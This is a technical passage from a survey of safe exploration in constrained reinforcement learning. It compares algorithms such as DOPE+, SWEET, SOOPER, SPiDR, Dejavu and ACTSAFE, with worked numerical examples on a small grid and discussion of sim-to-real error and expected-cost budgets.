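DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, gives each next state its own Bernstein width, which is roughly proportional to √P̂(s′|s,a). The probabilities sum to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their square roots sum to at most √S. This reduces the factor HS to about H√S. DOPE also searches over all the transition models in the confidence set, which requires the extended linear program.

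Yu and colleagues point out a small flaw in DOPE's bonus. When a next state occurs for the first time, its estimated probability rises from zero and its width can grow, so a visit can increase the total bonus. A safe policy that fitted the inflated budget in one episode might then exceed it in the next, which the proof assumes can't happen. They fix this by replacing the sum of square roots with its upper limit, √S, so the bonus never rises.

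Yu and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the bonus further with the variance argument for policy values. DOPE's bonus is based on the assumption that the future cost can vary by H at every step, so its variances could add up to H³ over an episode. Yu and colleagues show that they add up to at most 2H², which lets them replace the factor 2H in the transition bonus with 8√H.

| Algorithm | Length of the starting phase | Leading term of the regret |
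|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A / min{ζ, ζ²} | H³√(S³AK) / ζ |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A / ζ² | H³√(S²AK) / ζ |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A / ζ² | H^2.5·√(S²AK) / ζ |

The table leaves out constants and log terms. Even without constraints, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H^1.5·√(SAK). If the slack ζ is a fixed fraction of the horizon, the regret bound for DOPE+ grows with H at the same rate as this limit but is larger by a factor of √S.

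The improvement in DOPE+ matters only for very long runs. For the grid's horizon of 20, 8√H is 35.8 and 2H is 40, so the main coefficient hardly changes. The new bonus also adds several terms. One of them is at least 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the visit count, and it takes trillions of visits to become small on the grid.

In an experiment with three states, a horizon of 30 and 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE, and neither algorithm broke the constraint. With the theorem's constants, the additional term alone would have added more than 400 to the cost of every step, even ignoring its logarithm and for a pair visited in all 200,000 episodes. No policy other than the safe one could have passed that test, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants. It shows that the design can work in practice, but the proof doesn't explain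 why neither algorithm broke the constraint.

### When no safe policy is known

If the agent knows only that some policy has a cost below the budget, it can't avoid the risk of an early violation. Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual for this case. It uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and stays cautious by lowering the budget in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The penalty on cost rises after episodes whose estimated cost exceeds the lowered budget and falls after the others. Because cost enters as a penalty, the agent can plan by working backwards from the last step, without a linear program.

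The regret has the same leading term as for OptPess-LP, and the total violation stays below a constant of order H⁵S³A/ζ², up to log terms, however long the agent runs. However, this total lets episodes under the budget cancel episodes over it. An agent could exceed the budget by a large amount at the beginning and make up for it by staying under it later, so the guarantee offers little protection if early violations cause real damage.

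### Exploring before the reward is known

Designers sometimes choose a reward only after the agent has explored, or want to try several. For these cases, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, split learning into two phases. Their method, SWEET, first explores under a known cost function without any reward. It must then find a nearly optimal safe policy for any reward and any new constraint, using only the data it has already collected.

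SWEET computes an upper bound U on the error in each policy's estimated value. In the version for small state spaces, U is four times the square root of a sum of bonuses proportional to H/N. The agent follows a known safe policy until that policy's estimated cost plus U is well below the budget. After that, it chooses the policy with the largest U among those that pass the same safety test, because running that policy should teach it the most. It stops when the largest U falls below a threshold T.

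The agent has checked U only for policies that are safe under the first constraint, but its estimates are also accurate for policies that it was never allowed to follow and that the second constraint may permit. To see why, suppose we mix the most uncertain policy of all with the safe policy and gradually increase the uncertain policy's share. The estimated cost changes linearly, while U rises fastest at the beginning because Huang and colleagues construct it to be concave. When the mixture reaches the limit of the safety test, U has therefore completed at least as large a fraction of its total rise as the sum of estimated cost and U has. With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that sum can rise by at most 2, and it has already risen by at least the margin that the test reserves. Since U is at most T for this mixture, the uncertainty of every policy is at most 2T divided by that margin.

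For exploration under a constraint followed by unconstrained planning, SWEET needs on the order of

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes, where κ is the slack of the known safe policy and Δ is that of the safest policy, both on the scale from 0 to 1. If all margins count as constants, this matches the best result for unconstrained exploration, which is HS²A/ε², and that is what the title refers to. But on this scale the grid's slack is 1/20, so the factor 1/Δ² is 400. If planning also has to respect a new constraint with the same slack, the factor becomes 160,000. Safe exploration adds little only when the budget is generous.

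For very large state spaces, Huang and colleagues estimate transitions through a limited number of learned features. Their agent takes a random action with probability κ/6 at each of two steps in every episode. These actions can raise the expected cost by at most κ/3, and the algorithm lowers the budget by that amount in advance.

### Falling back in the middle of an episode

The algorithms so far choose a policy before an episode begins and follow it to the end. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, developed for robots with continuous states, can change its mind on the way. It starts from a cautious prior policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data, and uses it as a fallback. (SPIBB also keeps to a known policy where data are scarce, but it learns from a fixed batch.)

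Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy afterwards. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. In the practical version, a group of neural networks predicts the next state, and the spread of their predictions replaces the visit-based width.

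To find better policies, the agent plans in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid these takeovers whenever it can safely earn more. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can do the planning because the problem no longer includes the constraint. A single bonus for uncertain states encourages the agent both to look for reward and to enlarge the set of policies it can show to be safe.

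Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the budget with high probability and that the regret over N episodes is on the order of Γ^3.5·√N. Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics, and is small if they are smooth. The average regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). The proofs assume calibrated uncertainty and a prior policy that, from every state, uses no more of the budget than the best safe policy does.

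The safety rule checks each decision separately, however, and this isn't enough when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 1.1, the prior policy has zero cost from the start, and the model is perfect. An action leads with equal probability to a state where continuing with the prior policy has a cost of 0 or to one where it has a cost of 2. The expected cost is 1, so the rule allows the action. If the agent reaches the first state, it has incurred no cost so far, so the rule also allows another action with a cost of 1. The expected cost of the episode is then (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, which exceeds the budget.

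To avoid this, the agent could add up how much each departure from the prior policy raises the expected cost (the departure's cost advantage) and stop departing when the sum reaches the prior policy's slack. In the example, each of the two departures has an advantage of 1, so the agent would have to skip the second one. When outcomes are nearly predictable, the two rules differ little.

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained prior policies with altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training in all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did. It also worked with camera images as input, and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps.

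The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit.

### Bringing candidate policies from a simulator

An agent may also have practised on related tasks before it meets the real one. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that a simulator can produce many versions of a task, for example with different friction or obstacles, and that safety violations in the simulator do no harm. The learner selects representative versions, finds a nearly optimal policy for each and one policy that is safe for all of them, and records what reward and cost each policy should produce.

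In the real task, the agent doesn't know which version it is facing. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward, but at first it follows only the safe policy, and then it follows the candidate in a small share of episodes. On the grid, with the detour as the safe policy, a share of 1/20 would keep the average cost per episode within the budget even if the candidate incurred a cost of 1 at every step, because the average would then be 20/20 = 1, which equals the budget.

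The agent compares its average reward and cost with the predictions. If they differ by more than a confidence width, the candidate belongs to a different version, and the agent discards it and tries the next one. If they agree, the agent can increase the candidate's share of the mixture. The safe policy's cost is already known, so when the mixture's average cost is known to within w and the candidate's share is α, the candidate's own cost is known to within about w/α. This rules out the worst case and makes a larger share safe. The safe policy's share shrinks geometrically to almost zero. The relevant count here is the number of episodes run with a given mixture, whatever states they pass through.

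Up to log terms, the agent needs

C·H⁵ / (ζ²ε²)

samples from the real task, where C is the number of versions required to cover most of those that can occur and H stands for 1/(1−γ). Without practice, the corresponding result for DOPE+ is S²A·H⁶/(ζ²ε²). Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some collections of tasks, no algorithm can do better than their bound, even if it has a simulator of the real task. Practice removes the dependence on the number of states but not the factor 1/ζ².

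How much practice helps depends on C. For the grid, it helps if C is smaller than S²A·H, which is 50,000. Two versions count as the same only if their rewards, costs and transition probabilities all agree to within about ζε/H³, which is 1/8,000 for ε = 1. If only the probability of slipping varies, between 0 and 0.1, about 400 versions cover the range, and the agent needs roughly a hundredth of the samples that it would need learning from scratch. If the cost of the hazardous squares also varies, between 0.4 and 0.6, covering both ranges takes 400 × 800 = 320,000 versions, and learning from scratch has the better guarantee.

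Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method on a 7×7 grid with randomly drawn tasks. They report that it explored safely and learned more efficiently than both an earlier method with practice and methods without practice, including DOPE+. All of this depends on at least one of the simulator's versions being close to the real task. The agent can detect a wrong candidate from its rewards and costs, but it can't check the safe policy's margin this way before it begins.

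## What can more visits not correct?

The widths so far measure how far an estimate may lie from the mean of whatever process produced the samples. If the samples come from a simulator, that is the simulator's mean. Suppose the simulator's mean cost at a pair differs from the real one by β. The estimate ĉ then lies within

√(ln(2/δ′) / 2N) + β

of the real cost, where δ′ is the failure probability allotted to that one estimate. More calls shrink only the first term. The two terms are equal at N = ln(2/δ′)/(2β²), and calls beyond that point buy little. On the grid, δ′ is 0.00025, so for β = 0.05 the point comes at about 1,800 calls per pair, where the total error is at most 0.10. A hundred times as many calls lower this to 0.055, and no number of calls brings it below 0.05.

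### A narrow width around a wrong value

Extra calls can even make the robot less safe. Suppose the simulator gives the hazardous squares a mean cost of 0.45 instead of 0.5. The learner knows everything else and plans with the estimated cost plus the width. The table assumes the estimate equals the simulator's mean.

| Calls per hazardous pair | Width | Cost used for planning | Probability of going straight | Real expected cost |
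|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 1,800 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 7,200 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 180,000 | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.73 | 1.10 |

With few simulator calls, the confidence width happens to be large enough to cover the simulator's bias. With 180,000 calls, the learner can certify a policy that exceeds the real budget by 10%, because its statistics correctly describe the simulator rather than the real environment. A non-optimal expert causes the same problem in ICRL, where more demonstrations only increase the learner's confidence in a cost that doesn't exist.

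If β were known, the learner could add it to the width. The robot would then never go straight too often, but if the simulator were accurate, adding β would reduce the robot's reward by about 0.12 per episode. Finding β requires real samples, and as before, detecting a difference of 0.05 at a single pair takes about 600 visits.

Errors in the simulated transitions are harder to tolerate because they add up over an episode. An L1 error of 0.01 at every pair can change a policy's cost on the grid by up to 0.95, nearly the whole budget. A simulator that leaves out slips predicts zero cost for the detour, no matter how many times it is called.

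### Charging for disagreement between simulators

Engineers often respond to this gap with domain randomisation, which means training one policy on many versions of the simulator, for example with different friction. This method usually requires only that the average cost over the versions stay within the budget. If the versions of the grid have slip probabilities between 0 and 0.1, the detour has an average cost of about 0.08, but its cost is 0.17 if the real probability is 0.1.

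As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the difference. The real cost of a policy is at most

average simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × average of D.

D is the Wasserstein distance at a state-action pair, the smallest average distance the simulated next states must move to match the real ones. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The bound follows from the value-difference identity, because an error in the next-state distribution changes the expected future cost by at most L·D.

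If the learner adds a large enough multiple of D to the cost of each step, any policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality. The multiple in the paper contains an extra factor of 1/(1−γ), which only makes the policy more cautious. The learner doesn't know D, so SPiDR uses several versions of the simulator to predict the next state from the same state and action, and adds λ times the variance of the predictions to the step's cost.

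Proving that this penalty is large enough requires a limit on the mismatch between the simulator and reality, as well as a suitable λ, and simulated data alone can establish neither. If none of the simulator's versions includes slips, they all agree, and the penalty for slipping is zero for any λ. Adding versions measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't reveal an error they all share.

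As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. On both real robots, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit, whereas ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it despite having met it in simulation. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR because it drove more cautiously and overshot the target less often. In three simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch, eight versions were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

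### Learning a simulator that is harder to exploit

A learner that builds its own simulator from real data can influence where the errors fall. Most methods minimise the average prediction error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, object that a planner will seek out whatever errors raise its predicted reward. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one transition that a policy learns to repeat. They instead choose the simulator that minimises

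max over policies π of |real value of π − simulated value of π|.

They state this for rewards, but the same reasoning applies to costs.

Training proceeds in rounds. An adversary picks a policy, and the learner then updates the simulator. After T rounds, the average gap in value is at most

γR_max/(1−γ)^1.5 × √((E + regret/T)/2).

The regret compares the learner with the best single simulator in the class it can choose from, and regret/T goes to zero for a suitable learning method. E is the mismatch that remains even for that best simulator, so more training doesn't reduce it. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and simulated next states, summed over a discounted episode. (As stated, the theorem also counts the environment's own randomness in E, but the argument still holds if this is subtracted.) For γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, an E of 0.01 still allows a gap of 2 on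 a scale of 10.

A simpler version of the method trains on a fixed distribution of data. Like the learner with an expert's records, it needs data that cover the states a policy would exploit, or its guarantee doesn't hold. To find those states, Dann and colleagues train an agent whose reward at each state-action pair is the simulator's error there, much as BEAR uses the confidence width. In continuous control tasks, they report prediction errors 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller in the regions that matter for planning. However, this agent has to explore the real environment, and the method has no cost budget to keep it out of dangerous states.

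### Testing a policy on real data before it acts

A third approach leaves the simulator as it is and checks each policy learned in it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) assumes that a safe baseline policy is already running in the real environment. Its method, Dejavu, uses the baseline's episodes to estimate a new candidate policy's cost.

It does this by reweighting. Suppose the baseline on the grid goes straight with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. The learner multiplies the costs of recorded straight episodes by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the costs of recorded detours by 0.8. The weighted average tends to 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is the candidate's real expected cost. This calculation doesn't use the simulator, so the simulator's errors can't bias the result. If the baseline always took the detour, its records would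 contain no straight episodes to reweight, and the learner could not test the candidate.

The test resembles a bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. The learner starts with a capital of 1, which grows after episodes with a weighted cost below the limit and shrinks after the others. If the candidate's expected cost exceeded the limit, the probability that the capital ever reached 1/α would be at most α. The learner can therefore check after every episode and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/α.

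The candidate above stays 0.1 below the budget. If the learner chooses a good fixed bet, the first test would take an average of between about 1,800 and 3,700 baseline episodes, according to the formulas of Tangri and Calliess. The weights multiply over an episode, so policies that differ in many decisions are much harder to compare. If the probabilities differed by a factor of up to 1.2 at each of 20 steps, a weight could reach 38, and the lower end of that range would rise to about 61,000 episodes.

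A system that keeps improving its policy needs many tests, and a fixed failure probability per test would eventually add up to more than 1. Dejavu splits the total α into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1. It reuses the data after rejecting a candidate, and after accepting one it passes that test's share on to the next test. In the experiments, the probability of being unsafe was at most 0.025 for the initial policy and at most 0.075 for all later ones combined, so the chance that any deployed policy has an expected cost above the limit is at most 10%.

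A poor simulator slows this process, because it produces candidates that fail the test or pass it only narrowly. The guarantee itself requires that episodes be independent, that the real dynamics not change, and that the learner know an upper limit on the weights. Dejavu cuts off weights above that limit, so a limit that is too low makes the estimated cost too low. The learner also must not train the candidate on the current baseline's episodes, so it can't use them to correct the simulator either.

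In three simulated tasks with 20 runs each, Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe. SPiDR used no data from the target environment for training, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each environment. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit on the failure probability, since even 20 runs without a failure would only rule out probabilities above 14%.

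### When almost every count is zero or one

Counts cause a different problem when there are too many states. If the robot recorded its position on a 5-by-5-metre floor to the nearest millimetre, there would be 100 million state-action pairs. A thousand episodes provide 20,000 visits, so at least 99.98% of the counts would be zero, and most of the others would be one. The learner then has to draw conclusions about a state from visits to other states, which requires an assumption about how the states are related. The bounds for linear CMDPs assume that known features relate them.

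Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume that the reward and a safety value change by at most L per unit of distance. They estimate the value at a state from all samples within a distance λ, giving each a weight between 0 and 1. The sum of these weights, κ, takes the place of N. If all the weights are 1, κ is simply the number of nearby samples, and the width is

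Lλ + σ·√(1+κ)/κ × √(2·ln(2S·√(1+κ)/δ)),

where σ measures the noise. The second term shrinks roughly as 1/√κ, like an ordinary width. The first term is the bias from using samples taken elsewhere, and more visits don't reduce it.

In the synthetic test, a 20×20 grid, L is 0.08, λ is 1 and σ is 0.04. With δ = 0.05, the width is 0.33 for one nearby sample, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. After 10,000 samples it is 0.082, of which 0.08 is bias. The noise term falls below the bias after seven samples.

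A smaller λ reduces the bias but leaves fewer samples nearby. If n samples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional space, κ is proportional to n·λ^d. Choosing λ to minimise the sum of the two terms makes both proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error then takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 16 times in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten. For a single pair in a table, it takes only four times as many.

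The assumption about L matters most at the edge of a hazard. On the 5×5 grid, the cost jumps from 0 to 0.5 between neighbouring squares, so L must be at least 0.5 per square. If L were set to 0.08, visits to the detour could make the hazardous squares next to it look almost harmless. With L = 0.5 and λ = 1, the width never falls below 0.5.

Murali and colleagues also require known, deterministic transitions and a starting set of safe states. Their agent enters a new state only if it can show that the state is safe and that it can return from there. They tested the method on Martian terrain data, counting slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, and observed no violations. The guarantee in that test depends on the tangent of the slope never differing by more than 0.08 between neighbouring cells, and real terrain may not meet this condition.

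### Uncertainty from a model

A Gaussian process makes a more flexible assumption about smoothness. It treats the unknown function as random, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the values at two points are related. After observing data, it gives a mean and a standard deviation at every point. If all N samples come from the same point, the prior variance is k and the noise has standard deviation σ, the remaining variance is

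1/(1/k + N/σ²),

or about σ²/N. The Gaussian process then behaves like a visit count, and elsewhere a sample counts for less the more weakly the kernel relates the two points.

To obtain a guaranteed width, the learner multiplies this standard deviation by

B + √(2(G + 1 + ln(d/δ))),

where d is the number of state variables, G measures how much the data could reveal about the function, and B limits its size and roughness. The learner must know B and choose a kernel that fits the true function. For 100 samples at a single point, with k = B = 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 5.1 and the width is 0.05. If the true function is rougher than B allows, the guarantee no longer holds.

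*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses these widths for unknown dynamics. Its agent follows only policies that stay within the budget in every model within the widths. Among these it first picks the policy with the most uncertainty, as SWEET does, and later the one with the highest reward. The paper proves that every episode is safe with high probability and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. The number of episodes required contains a factor of T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. For T = 20 and ε = 1, this factor is 64 million.

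Finding the worst model within the widths is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw M models from the Gaussian process before learning starts and require the policy to be safe in each of them. As data arrive, they clip the models to the current widths. The method is safe if at least one model stays within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere and the learner lowers the budget by

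ζ·√d × T²C_max/σ,

where C_max is the largest cost of a step and σ is again the noise. This reduction must be smaller than the slack of the initial safe policy. With d = 2, T = 20, σ = 0.1 and both C_max and the slack equal to 1, ζ has to be below 0.0002.

Such a close match is rare, so M must be about

ln(1/δ) × e^(d(B²/2 + φ)),

where φ increases as ζ gets smaller. With 45 state variables, as in their race-car experiment, and B = 1, this exceeds 17 billion even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. In two simulated tasks with Gaussian processes, their agent stayed safe throughout, whereas planning with only the average model broke the constraint in both.

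### What survives with neural networks

The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of samples, so for large problems both methods use an ensemble of neural networks instead and measure uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differ, as in SOOPER. The ActSafe proof can be extended to any model whose widths contain the true dynamics with the stated probability, but neither paper proves that an ensemble's widths do. Networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, just as several versions of a simulator can.

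The evidence for the neural versions is therefore experimental. ActSafe first collected 200,000 steps without a safety requirement. It then had far fewer violations than other methods in standard tasks with camera images, but still exceeded the limit once in a task with rare rewards. Vignola and colleagues' ensemble version, which started with recorded real trajectories, kept a real race car within its cost limit in three repetitions.

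Dejavu's guarantee still holds with neural networks because it is not a claim about a model. The candidate policy can come from any network, as long as the learner can compute the policy's action probabilities and the test's conditions hold. However, the learner needs a safe baseline that already takes, at least occasionally, every action the candidate would take.

### An expected cost within the budget

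The budget limits only the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed it even when the learner knows the real environment perfectly. On the grid, the best policy goes straight with probability 2/3, and half of the straight episodes have a cost of 2 or 3. One episode in three therefore exceeds the budget of 1. More visits do not change this fraction, because it comes from the policy and the environment rather than from errors in the estimates.

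The budget still limits how often high costs occur. By Markov's inequality, a budget of 1 on expected cost allows a cost of 20 or more in at most 5% of episodes. But 5% is far too many if each such episode is a serious accident. Dejavu's guarantee has the same limit, because Dejavu defines a policy as safe if the policy's expected cost is low enough.

A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds 1. This requires a new cost, which is 1 at the step where the running total first exceeds 1 and 0 at every other step. The expected sum of the new cost over an episode equals that probability, so the methods for CMDPs apply again. The state must now record whether the total so far is 0, 1, or more than 1, which triples the number of state-action pairs to 300. If at most 5% of episodes may exceed a total of 1, a robot that chooses between the two routes at the start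 can go straight only 10% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 15⅓ to 14.2.

Murali and colleagues go further and require every state the agent visits to be safe, because a single violation may cause damage. They can prove that this holds with high probability because their transitions are known and deterministic. Vignola and colleagues leave such a guarantee for complex random dynamics to future work. In the earlier example with 5% slips, the detour's expected cost is only 0.079, but about 14% of episodes enter a hazardous square. More visits would make the estimate of that 14% more precise but would not reduce the risk itself.
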